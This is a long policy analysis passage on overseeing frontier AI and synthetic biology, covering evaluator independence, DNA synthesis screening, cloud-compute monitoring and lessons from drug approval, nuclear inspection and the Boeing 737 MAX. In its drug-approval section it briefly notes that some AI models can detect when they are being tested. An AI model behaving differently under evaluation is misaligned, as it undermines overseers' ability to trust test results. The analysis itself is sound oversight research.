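Companies choose their evaluators and privately negotiate with them much of what they can do. As recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Within days, Anthropic had softened its position with some evaluators. It said this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. The companies feared that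 evaluators might take secrets to rivals. One idea under discussion was to stop staff embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets but make it harder for companies to share a small group of specialists.

Money can also compromise an evaluator, because one that expects years of business from a client has a reason not to upset it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that both firms expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

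Who controls when findings are published also matters. OpenAI's principles for assessors, published in September, include time for the company to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but less so for a finding that managers ignored their own threshold.

Even a well-funded evaluator with the right to publish may be checking a company against standards the company wrote. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) raises this objection to a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June. Under the proposal, a developer would write its own framework, report on its own performance and decide what to leave out, and the annual audit would test whether it had followed that framework. A company that set a high risk threshold could therefore pass easily,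 while a more cautious one might fail. Khan suggests that developers file an unredacted report with a regulator and that someone outside the company settle disputes over redactions.

Developers can reasonably reply that they know their models best and that nobody else has better tests ready. Khan herself notes that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's proposal would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that evaluates frontier models, develop the methods together with the companies whose models it would test. Excluding the companies would probably make the tests worse, but the companies don't need to control every test. An outside evaluator could add a few tests of its own at each checkpoint, keep them secret so that nobody can train the model to pass them, and publish its own judgement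 of whether the model has crossed a threshold.

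## Can suppliers of DNA and computing power act as checkpoints?

Developers come to suppliers for DNA and computing power, so suppliers can refuse an order without having to inspect the developer's work. A DNA company can decline to make a dangerous sequence, and a cloud company can decline to rent out its chips. By contrast, an outside evaluator at an AI company sees only what the company agrees to show, and a biosafety committee learns about an experiment mainly from the researcher who wants to do it.

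A supplier makes a good checkpoint if developers can't easily do without it, if it can recognise a dangerous order, and if it has a reason to refuse it. DNA companies are better placed than computing providers to recognise danger, but large amounts of computing power are harder to get elsewhere than DNA is.

### How a DNA company screens an order

Suppose a university virologist orders a gene from a dangerous virus for vaccine research. The supplier's software compares her order with databases of known pathogens and toxins and flags a match, which regulators call a sequence of concern. Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that staff then look into the customer, her institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the gene. They might confirm that she works where she says she does, ask what the gene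 is for, and contact her university's biosafety office. If the answers are unconvincing, the company can refuse the order and report it. It can also keep records that would help investigators trace the DNA later.

Checking a customer's identity isn't enough, because she can be who she claims to be and still have no good reason to want part of a virus. US government guidance from 2023, summarised in ASPR's *SynNA Companion Guide*, asks suppliers to verify a customer's legitimacy if an order contains a sequence of concern, or if the customer is buying certain machines for making DNA. The fuller check therefore often depends on screening software flagging the order. Gammack warns that the software is less reliable when someone has used AI to design a sequence unlike anything in the databases. Tests have found gaps in screening, although software companies fixed one before researchers published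 it, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*.

### Ten dangerous orders in a million

Even accurate screening produces mostly false alarms, because dangerous orders are so rare. Suppose suppliers receive a million orders in a year, of which ten are dangerous. Their software detects 95% of the dangerous orders and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

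Dangerous orders flagged: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

Harmless orders flagged: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Staff would have about 10,000 flagged orders to review, and only about one in a thousand would be dangerous. A company that refused every flagged order would turn away roughly a thousand legitimate customers for each dangerous one. At half an hour each, the reviews would take about 5,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for three people. The industry as a whole could afford that, but reviewers who have seen 900 false alarms in a row may not check the next order carefully.

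The customer check makes the flags much more useful. If it clears 99% of the legitimate customers and stops 90% of the dangerous ones, staff are left with about 100 harmless orders and eight or nine dangerous ones. About one in 13 of the remaining orders is dangerous, and there are few enough for a supplier or the police to investigate properly.

These figures are invented. Nobody knows how many dangerous orders people place, and in most years there may be none. The calculation also assumes that every order goes to a company that screens, but someone with bad intentions needs to find only one that doesn't. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. That count probably exaggerates the gap, since the biggest companies generally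 screen and some others may do so without advertising it.

Suppliers that skip screening can also undercut those that do it. Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally loses a sale, and Gammack complains that a less careful competitor may win the business. Many DNA companies have therefore asked for compulsory rules. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter calling for such rules, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

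Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biosecurity, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, add that it shouldn't be easy for a bad actor to tell which suppliers might let an order through. This second aim is important because if 80% of suppliers screened with the 95% detection rate above, a dangerous customer who picked one at random would have a 76% chance of being flagged, but one who knew which suppliers didn't screen could order from them and avoid being flagged.

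### Which DNA rules are binding?

As of December 2026, screening is still largely voluntary in the US, the UK and the EU, but the US has issued a policy that will make it a condition of federal research funding.

*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that private organisations developed the first screening software in the mid-2000s and that the US government published voluntary guidance in 2010. In April 2024 the Biden administration announced that scientists with federal life sciences funding would have to buy from suppliers that screened. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* explains that the first stage, for sequences of at least 200 letters (nucleotides), was due to begin in April 2025. A stricter stage, for sequences of at least 50 letters, was to follow in October 2026. President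 Trump's order of 5 May 2025 on biological research gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the 2024 framework.

The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. It requires people and institutions with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, only from approved suppliers. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit, sets out what suppliers must do to qualify. Suppliers must check every order of 50 letters or more with a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.

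The main improvement on the 2024 framework is outside testing. Suppliers previously vouched mostly for themselves, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. NIST will now write the standards and test both screening services and suppliers, and the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, even if only one researcher was at fault. The requirements will take effect in phases, and the whole policy will not be in force until October 2027.

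Scientists quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) welcomed the policy but saw limits. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but said NIST has a lot to do quickly and may not get the money. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University said scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering DNA made from scratch. She thinks governments should also spend more on vaccines and preparing hospitals, which would help in a natural pandemic too.

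The largest gap is privately funded research. About a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to an estimate in *A risk-based framework*, and the new policy doesn't bind the people who do it. NTI notes that suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but a supplier that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

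Congress could close this gap. U.S. Congress' *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a Senate bill with a sponsor from each party, would cover anyone who sells synthetic DNA to buyers in the United States, whoever funds them. The Commerce Department would have a year to write the rules. It would also have to audit suppliers, test them at random, and set up a confidential way to spot related orders at different companies. To limit the burden, the bill allows faster checks for established universities and exempts clearly harmless products from customer checks. A company that broke the rules could owe up to $750,000. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) records that a House bill, H.R. 10197, was introduced on 31 August 2026 and then sent to committee. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so unless Congress acts very quickly, their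 sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

The UK published detailed screening guidance in October 2024, but suppliers don't have to follow it. The EU has no binding rule across all its members either. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require every business making or selling synthetic DNA in the EU to screen. In the proposal, published by the Council of the European Union, the Commission argues that different or missing national rules raise companies' costs and weaken prevention. The Act is mostly about making European health biotechnology more competitive, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), so its progress may depend on arguments that have little to do with screening. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) expect the Act to be adopted in 2027.

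| | Position in December 2026 | Which suppliers it covers | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US policy of November 2026 | Issued; fully in force from October 2027 | Those selling to scientists with federal life sciences funding | Buyers lose funding for up to five years |
| US Senate bill | Pending | All that sell to buyers in the US | $750,000 for a company |
| UK guidance | Voluntary | All, as advice | None |
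| EU Biotech Act | Proposed | All that make or sell in the EU | 5% of annual worldwide revenue |

### Machines on the laboratory bench

A benchtop synthesis machine lets a laboratory print its own DNA, so no supplier sees the order. Laboratories want these machines mostly for their speed. The Scientist's *DNA Script expands global access to on-demand DNA synthesis with distributor agreements*, a company announcement, describes a machine that makes short single strands of DNA within a few hours. The company has appointed distributors in Latin America, South Korea and Japan, where researchers may otherwise wait a long time for deliveries.

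The new American policy deals with this by building the check into the machine. A covered machine must refuse any job that a verified screening service hasn't authorised, and it may work offline only under conditions that NIST has approved. This makes the manufacturer a checkpoint in place of the DNA company. Manufacturers may also find it cheaper to build one version for everyone, which would give private laboratories the same controls without a law requiring them.

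But the policy covers only new machines. It encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones, so machines without these controls could stay in use for years. The Senate bill would cover manufacturers and resellers that sell to any American buyer. The EU's proposal also includes screening and reporting duties for benchtop equipment, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*.

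These machines are a limited threat to screening as long as they make only short strands, because a user who wants a whole gene still has to join many strands correctly, which takes skill and time. A cheap machine that reliably printed whole genes would be much harder to control, and the best time to build in checks is before such machines are common.

### What a cloud company can tell about its customer

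A cloud company can estimate the size of a training run from the number of chips a customer rents and the length of the rental. Suppose a customer rents 30,000 chips for 100 days (8.64 million seconds). Each chip can do at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice does useful work at about 40% of that rate:

30,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is just over the threshold in the state laws on frontier AI. But the cloud company has to guess the 40%. At 30%, the total would be about 7.8 × 10²⁵, and at 50% it would be about 1.3 × 10²⁶. The company can therefore tell that the customer is doing a very large amount of computing, but not always whether the run has exceeded the legal threshold. If the customer rented half the chips from a rival, neither supplier's records would show a run near the threshold.

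The way computing power is used gives some clues about its purpose. In a typical pretraining run, thousands of chips exchange data almost constantly for weeks. A model that answers customers' questions usually runs as many smaller jobs, and demand rises and falls with the time of day. Post-training is harder to recognise, because a model learning by trial and error must produce huge numbers of answers, which can look a lot like ordinary use. As developers do more of this kind of training, usage records will become a less reliable guide.

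None of these clues shows what the model is learning. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP could produce a model that helps with cyberattacks or one that predicts the weather, and the bill would look the same. A biological model the size of Evo 2 might not stand out. A supplier also can't tell from usage records whether the developer has tested its model or protected the weights. Contracts and encryption often prevent the supplier from inspecting the customer's data and software, and most customers would object to an inspection even where it was possible.

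Some suppliers also have a financial stake in the customers they would be monitoring. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic while selling it computing power. These suppliers might hesitate to report a company they have invested in. Google also trains frontier models in its own data centres, so there is no outside supplier to monitor that work.

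### Customer checks, training reports and chip controls

Governments have made several proposals to use computing suppliers for oversight, but most have failed or lapsed. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finished the rule a year later, when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI that had called for the reports. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to check customers who bought enough computing power to train a frontier model, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

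Neither the EU's AI Act nor the American state laws on frontier AI require cloud companies to check who is training a model. Cloud companies do verify payments and screen for sanctions. The Commerce Department also warned in May 2025 that they may need a licence to let certain foreign customers, including Chinese ones, train models meant for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. This applies if the company knows the model's purpose, but a company that asks customers few questions may not know it.

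US reporting rules for large training runs have a similar history. The 2023 order required developers to tell the government about runs of more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Owners of computing clusters had to report any that could theoretically do more than 10²⁰ operations a second, equivalent to about 100,000 of the chips in the example above. Both requirements ended with the order. The EU still requires the Commission to be notified about large models, but by developers rather than suppliers of computing power.

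A supplier's report would be useful even if it gave only a name, a number of chips and a date. It would help solve the circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe, because regulators would have a reason to ask about an internal model before the developer disclosed it. A developer would also take a bigger risk by staying silent about a large run on the grounds that the model was still a research project.

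Chip export controls are the only one of these measures with a substantial record of enforcement. Since October 2022 American companies have needed a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China. The Biden administration tried to extend licensing to most of the world in January 2025, with security conditions for large data centres abroad, but the Trump administration abandoned that rule in May. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began judging applications to sell some chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them.

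Export controls on chips are meant to slow a rival country, and they are a poor substitute for oversight of development. Officials learn from a licence application who is buying the chips and where they are going, but a company building a data centre in Texas doesn't need to apply. Controls on shipping also don't generally stop a foreign developer from renting the same chips in a third country. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the controls to such remote access, but it also needed the Senate's approval. Some members of Congress want exported chips to transmit their location, which would help officials find smuggled chips but not learn about the models trained on them.

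### Comparing the two checkpoints

| | DNA | Computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | More than 700 known suppliers | A handful of leading chip companies and large clouds |
| Substitutes | Other suppliers, benchtop machines, altering existing organisms | The developer's own data centre, older or foreign chips |
| Privacy | Supplier reads the design, which may be a trade secret | Supplier can measure use without reading the customer's data |
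| Cost | Many small orders to check | Few large customers to check; chip controls also cost sales |
| Movement abroad | Customers can order from another country | Customers can rent from another country, but chip factories take years to build |

Computing power is easier to monitor than DNA synthesis because the industry is more concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, and only a few dozen customers could plausibly pay for a frontier training run. Regulators could examine every such run individually, so they wouldn't face anything like 10,000 false alarms, but they would find it hard to decide what to make of each run.

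Privacy is a bigger problem for DNA than for computing power, since a drug company's order may reveal what it plans to sell. The Senate bill would exempt customer information in these submissions from public records requests. Computing suppliers could report the size of a run without disclosing anything about the model, although the run's size and timing might still interest a competitor.

DNA screening is a heavier financial burden for small suppliers, which can't spread the cost of software and specialist staff over many orders. Mehta and Hopkins warn that strict rules could therefore entrench the largest companies. They suggest expanding the market for outside screening services, so that small suppliers can buy checks instead of building their own systems.

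Movement abroad weakens both checkpoints, but a large market can also influence foreign suppliers. American buyers make 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases. Mehta and Hopkins argue that a US rule for everyone selling to them could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders, because foreign companies would have to comply to keep those customers. China has about 34% of the world's suppliers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, and some of the largest, including BGI, already belong to the industry's voluntary screening consortium. The argument is weaker for suppliers that sell only locally. Zakaria and colleagues describe interviews in 15 African countries where researchers reported little or no screening, largely because few of those countries have clear rules.

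### Cheaper training and cheaper machines

More efficient training would gradually defeat a fixed computation threshold. Suppose the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. A model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need about 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three years:

10²⁶ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The developer would need about 1,100 of the same chips, instead of 30,000 for 100 days. It could probably buy those outright, and no cloud company would see the run.

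But the most capable models of that time would probably still need enormous clusters, because the leading developers tend to spend their efficiency gains on better models. A checkpoint based on computing power would therefore still catch the first developers to build a model with a new ability, but miss those who did so with less computing power a few years later. The delay has some value if governments use it to prepare, but less if someone steals or publishes the first model, since others could then get the ability without training a model themselves.

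Cheap synthesis machines could weaken DNA screening more abruptly than efficient AI training could weaken checks on computing power. A laboratory that owns a machine without built-in screening can avoid DNA suppliers altogether, whereas efficient training only reduces the amount of computing power a developer has to buy. Built-in screening would preserve the checkpoint if manufacturers in most countries adopted it and someone kept the software up to date.

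Regulators could lower the threshold to account for efficient training, but they would then have many more runs to examine. Many ordinary companies and some universities could obtain a cluster of 1,100 chips, and nearly all of them do harmless work. Computing suppliers would then have the same trouble with false alarms as DNA companies, but they would have no sequence to check.

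## Have process rules made other industries safer?

Process rules have made some industries safer, but the gains are often modest and some programmes have achieved nothing. Nobody has measured whether rules on AI development or DNA orders prevent harm, so the evidence comes from older industries. The best studies are of pollution and food poisoning, which are common enough to measure. Nuclear power and aviation are more like AI because their worst accidents are rare and severe, but the evidence there is mostly case histories.

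### Factories that had to write a plan

By the 1990s, 14 American states had laws that made factories plan how to use or release fewer toxic chemicals. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) traces the Massachusetts law to a cluster of childhood leukaemia cases that residents blamed on contamination. Industry agreed to compulsory planning because it feared that the state would otherwise ban some chemicals. Massachusetts factories don't have to carry out their plans, so laws like this one are a good test of whether planning changes anything by itself.

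Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used federal records of toxic releases from just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. She compared the change in releases at plants under planning laws with the change at plants elsewhere. Suppose average releases fell from 100,000 pounds to 60,000 in the states with planning laws, and from 100,000 to 75,000 in the others. Only the difference between the two falls would count as the laws' effect:

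40,000 − 25,000 = 15,000 pounds

Those figures are invented, but Bennear did find larger reductions at the regulated plants, which were also more likely to change their production to create less waste. Coglianese and Nash report in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that she had estimated the extra reduction at nearly 60,000 pounds in an earlier analysis.

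The main weakness is that states chose whether to pass these laws. A state whose voters worried about pollution may have put pressure on factories in other ways too. The plants also reported their own releases, and a pound of a mild irritant counted the same as a pound of a deadly chemical.

The advantage seems to have faded about six years after a state adopted its law. Managers probably found the cheap savings first, and the laws didn't require the expensive ones.

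Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, followed nearly 6,500 plants from 1988 to 2003. Using differences in when states started their pollution-prevention programmes, they estimated that the programmes cut a plant's annual releases by 11–15%. However, these programmes offered mainly advice, training, grants and awards, sometimes with filing fees and penalties for failing to report, so the result is weaker evidence about the effects of compulsory planning. The sample also left out plants that opened, closed or stopped having to report during those 16 years.

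Their more useful finding for AI is that fees and penalties changed releases only of chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. Technical advice reduced only releases that conventional pollution rules didn't already cover.

### Better paperwork without better results

Some programmes look successful only because of their baseline year. In 1998 the Environmental Protection Agency launched a voluntary scheme for metal-finishing firms, and more than 300 joined. They could show they polluted less than in 1992, but Coglianese and Nash report that many of the improvements came before the scheme began.

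Other firms improved their procedures and little else. In a study cited by Coglianese and Nash, British facilities with formal environmental management systems kept better records and trained staff better than similar facilities, but had no fewer accidents or enforcement actions. Most of the research they review links such systems to lower pollution. But much of it covers firms that chose to adopt a system, and these may have been more careful to begin with.

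Legal scholars call the problem "symbolic compliance". A law sets a vague duty, a company creates a procedure to satisfy it, and courts accept the procedure as evidence of care even if staff work as they did before. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical research, suggests this may already be happening in AI companies. It recommends that regulators rely less on exhaustive reporting and more on accountability within companies' decision-making. A safety team that can't delay a launch after writing a critical assessment would be an obvious warning sign.

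Paperwork takes time and costs money even when it achieves little. At a conference that Coglianese and Nash summarised, one participant guessed that a federal rule on chemical accidents took up nearly 100,000 hours of managers' time a year and cost tens of millions of dollars.

### Hazard plans for juice and meat

In October 1996, apple juice caused a large outbreak of food poisoning in the United States. The FDA later required juice processors to write hazard plans, and phased the rule in by business size between 2002 and 2004. Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP*, used outbreak data from 1998 to 2008 to compare the change in juice-related illness with the change in a group that the rule didn't affect. They estimated that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year, and found that its benefits compared well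 with its costs.

This estimate is based on few outbreaks. Officials recorded 21 outbreaks from juice between 1995 and 2005, about two a year, so one unusually large outbreak could shift the result. Many people with food poisoning also never appear in outbreak data.

The estimate also doesn't show that hazard plans alone work, because the rule required a measurable result too. The FDA's advisers had recommended combining the plans with a "5-log reduction" in dangerous microbes, according to Food Safety Magazine's *Recent FDA Juice HACCP Regulations*, and the final rule did so. A 5-log reduction is a cut by a factor of 100,000, so a process that starts with a million bacteria may leave no more than ten. Processors could choose how to achieve this reduction.

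Meat and poultry provide better evidence on whether safety gains last. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture (USDA) required slaughterhouses and processors to adopt hazard plans and set limits on how many samples could contain *Salmonella*. Before the rule, about 20% of broiler chickens tested positive. The figure fell to around 10% in the rule's early years, rose to about 16% by 2005, and fell again to about 7% by 2008. USDA didn't design these tests to be nationally representative, so the figures are only a rough guide to national rates.

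The plants had hazard plans throughout, so the plans can't explain both the rise and the second fall. Changes in enforcement are a more likely explanation. In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that USDA could not shut down Supreme Beef, a Texas meat grinder, just because it had failed *Salmonella* tests. From 2006 USDA tested the worst plants more often and moved towards publishing their names. Other things changed in those years, but the timing suggests that companies paid more attention when a bad result had consequences.

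### How drug developers get permission in stages

American drug law once controlled the sale of drugs more strictly than their development. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, repeatedly refused to approve it because the safety evidence was inadequate, and the drug turned out to cause severe birth defects. But the company had already given more than two million tablets to over a thousand American doctors as part of supposed trials. Officials learned of 17 affected births in the United States, some involving tablets from abroad.

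Congress responded in 1962 with a law that extended the FDA's control to human trials and required evidence that a drug is effective, in addition to evidence that it is safe. The table lists the main steps today, with a rough AI equivalent for each. None of the four main AI laws requires a developer to get permission at any of these steps.

| Step | What happens | Rough AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
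| Laboratory evidence | The company tests the drug in cells and animals | Tests on small models and training checkpoints |
| Authorisation for human trials | The company submits its results and trial plan, and may start after 30 days unless the FDA objects | Permission for staff to use the model |
| Phase 1 | Usually 20–100 people take the drug, mainly to check safety and dose | A few staff use it under close supervision |
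| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients take it, giving early evidence of whether it works | More staff use it, with wider permissions |
| Phase 3 | Typically 300–3,000 patients take it, usually compared with a placebo or existing treatment | Selected customers use it |
| Approval | The FDA reviews the evidence and may inspect the factory | General release |

An ethics committee must also approve each trial. Manufacturing controls apply during these steps, because a good trial result is no use if the factory later makes something different. Once a drug is approved, the company must keep reporting side effects and get FDA agreement for major changes to how it makes the drug.

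Starting with a small trial limits the harm if a product proves dangerous. In 2006, six men in a London trial received an experimental antibody, TGN1412, which had seemed safe in monkeys. All six suffered organ failure, though they survived. The trial's staff had dosed them only minutes apart, and regulators afterwards advised leaving longer gaps between the first volunteers. Small drug trials protect the public because a dose harms only the person who takes it. They offer much less protection against a virus that spreads or an AI model stolen from the pilot group.

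It is hard to measure how much safer the whole system has made medicine, since no similar country went without one. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, often because the trials show they don't work. But the trials also keep useful drugs from patients for years. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. He compared the actual number with a projection from earlier trends, so part of the drop he attributed to the law may have had other causes.

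### Should AI copy drug approval?

The best-known proposal to borrow from the FDA is *Safe before sale* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The institute interviewed 20 experts and reviewed the literature, focusing mainly on the FDA's rules for the riskiest medical devices rather than those for drugs. Both sets of rules require developers to provide sufficient evidence before moving to the next stage.

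The institute recommends that AI developers notify regulators of large training runs, document their data and models, and submit to outside audits. A regulator would then have to approve a foundation model (a general-purpose model that others build on) before it went on the market. Developers would help pay for the regulators, who would have the power to demand evidence.

The proposal is weakest on internal use, because its main regulatory check comes at the point of sale. A developer would have to tell regulators about a big training run, but could then apparently let its staff use the model for months without approval. Drug companies face an important check before the first volunteer takes a dose. The closest AI equivalent would be requiring permission before internal deployment, which is more demanding than the institute's proposal.

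The institute acknowledges that compliance costs could drive out small developers and help the largest companies. It suggests lighter requirements for companies with few users, but a small company could still have a very dangerous model.

Delay is a bigger problem for AI than for drugs. A drug's molecule stays the same while officials review it, but an AI developer may retrain a model every week. If a review took six months, the regulator might approve an outdated version. Regulators could speed up reviews by checking the developer's controls and limiting what it may change without new approval, but they would then be approving a range of models, some of which didn't exist yet.

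The hardest objection is that AI has no agreed endpoints for a risk such as helping someone to make a biological weapon. Endpoints are the outcomes that a trial measures, such as survival after five years. Karnofsky notes that the FDA generally judges drugs by predefined indicators of health. He adds that well-founded answers about such a risk from AI may not be available until models that clearly pose it already exist.

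Even a clear endpoint would not help much with very rare failures. If *n* patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, statisticians can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/*n*:

3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000

Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million would take about three million trials with no failures. A developer could run that many automated tests, but the tests would have to resemble real use, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

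The AI Now Institute (2024), a New York research group, therefore thinks that FDA-style approval suits particular applications better than foundation models. Officials can ask whether a tool reads X-rays accurately, but they can't list in advance everything that might go wrong with a general model. The institute suggests that financial regulation, which addresses risks that spread through a whole system, may be a better guide for foundation models. It still wants developers to document these models, because nobody can properly evaluate an application without knowing about the model it is built on.

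I would put the emphasis slightly differently.

A regulator can check the precautions around a model, such as who can copy the weights and whether a test environment is cut off from the internet, without a list of every possible harm. It could approve those precautions before the developer uses the model internally, even while tests of the model itself remain unreliable.

### Inspectors who work at the plant

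The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing inspectors permanently at nuclear plants in the late 1970s, and has long kept at least two at each operating site. These resident inspectors walk round the plant, read the control-room logs, attend meetings and watch staff test safety equipment. Kwon and Casper note that the inspectors can also see monitoring data in real time. Specialists visit to examine areas such as fire protection, and a plant that performs badly gets more inspections.

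Unlike the embedded assessors at AI companies, resident inspectors at nuclear plants work for a public authority, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can order a plant to shut down. The commission also limits how long inspectors stay at one site so that they don't become too friendly with the people they inspect.

American nuclear plants have had far fewer unplanned shutdowns since the 1980s, but nobody can say how much of the decline is due to resident inspectors. Every plant has them, so there is no comparison group. The industry also set up its own inspection body after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, which may also have contributed.

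Inspectors on site can still miss a problem, and their agency can fail to act. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor's lid. Only a stainless steel lining about a centimetre thick still held back the high-pressure water. NRC staff had seen signs of acid deposits two years earlier without recognising how serious they were. In late 2001 the agency wanted plants like Davis-Besse to shut down and check for cracks by the end of the year, but it let Davis-Besse's owner wait until February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that a wish to spare the company expense had strongly influenced that decision.

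### How the Boeing 737 MAX escaped proper review

Aviation has some of the strictest development rules of any industry. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner's design before airlines can fly it, and it reviews plans, analyses and test flights during development. It doesn't have enough engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. At Boeing, about 1,500 people worked in this system, while the FAA office overseeing them had fewer than 50.

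Boeing designed the 737 MAX as an update of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in the 1960s, which let Boeing keep many older features without meeting every newer standard. The new model's engines were larger and mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that could automatically push the nose down.

MCAS originally worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It needed signals from two kinds of sensor and could move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds. The new version could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees each time, do so repeatedly, and act on a single faulty reading of the wing's angle to the air.

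The change to MCAS was material, but the Transportation Department's inspector general found that key FAA certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training didn't know about it, although the FAA's test-flight staff did. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and correct it within seconds. It persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and later admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the agency about the system.

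A faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees for decades while flying became much safer, so delegation alone doesn't explain the failure. But the employees who did this work at Boeing depended on the company for their careers, and in a 2016 company survey 39% of those who answered reported undue pressure. Nobody outside the company had a full picture of the changed system. In 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about critical systems, and told the FAA to check assumptions about pilots' reactions before delegating work on those systems.

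For AI, the change to MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX is the more worrying part of the case. Aircraft makers have to document design changes and fit them into a certification plan, yet the people who needed to know about this one did not learn of it. AI developers change their models far more often and mostly decide for themselves which changes matter.

### When do process rules work?

Researchers don't yet have a tested method to give regulators. The National Academies' *Summary Assessment*, the closing chapter of a 2018 study of dangerous industries, says that claims about different types of regulation are too often anecdotal. Still, the cases above have enough in common to suggest what AI and synthetic biology would need.

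Process rules work best against hazards that people already understand. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) gives the example of steel pipelines. Engineers know that a weak electric current prevents corrosion on the outside of a pipe, so regulators require one. Damage from digging depends on who lives and works near the pipe, so each operator must also write its own prevention plan. Many hazards in biology are well understood, because laboratories have long experience of containing known microbes, though not organisms unlike any in nature. In AI, theft and badly isolated test environments are familiar security problems that ordinary rules could address. People understand much less well why a model pursues goals that its developers didn't intend.

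The controls also have to be measurable. Juice processors had a numerical target, and penalties reduced toxic releases only where regulators could monitor them. An inspector can test a laboratory's air filters or send a DNA company a disguised order for a dangerous sequence. At an AI company, an inspector could check access records and internet connections, but could not measure as reliably whether a model is safe to trust. Rules for AI will therefore be more reliable at first if they focus on such controls around the model.

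Capable inspectors are expensive. The Ada Lovelace Institute reported in 2023 that Britain's nuclear regulator had about 700 staff and £90 million a year, and that its aviation regulator had over 1,000 staff and £140 million a year. The institute argued that AI regulators need similar funding. The American states now receiving AI companies' reports have no AI regulator on that scale. Many universities employ trained biosafety officers, but these officers work for the institutions they check, and many private American laboratories have no outside inspector.

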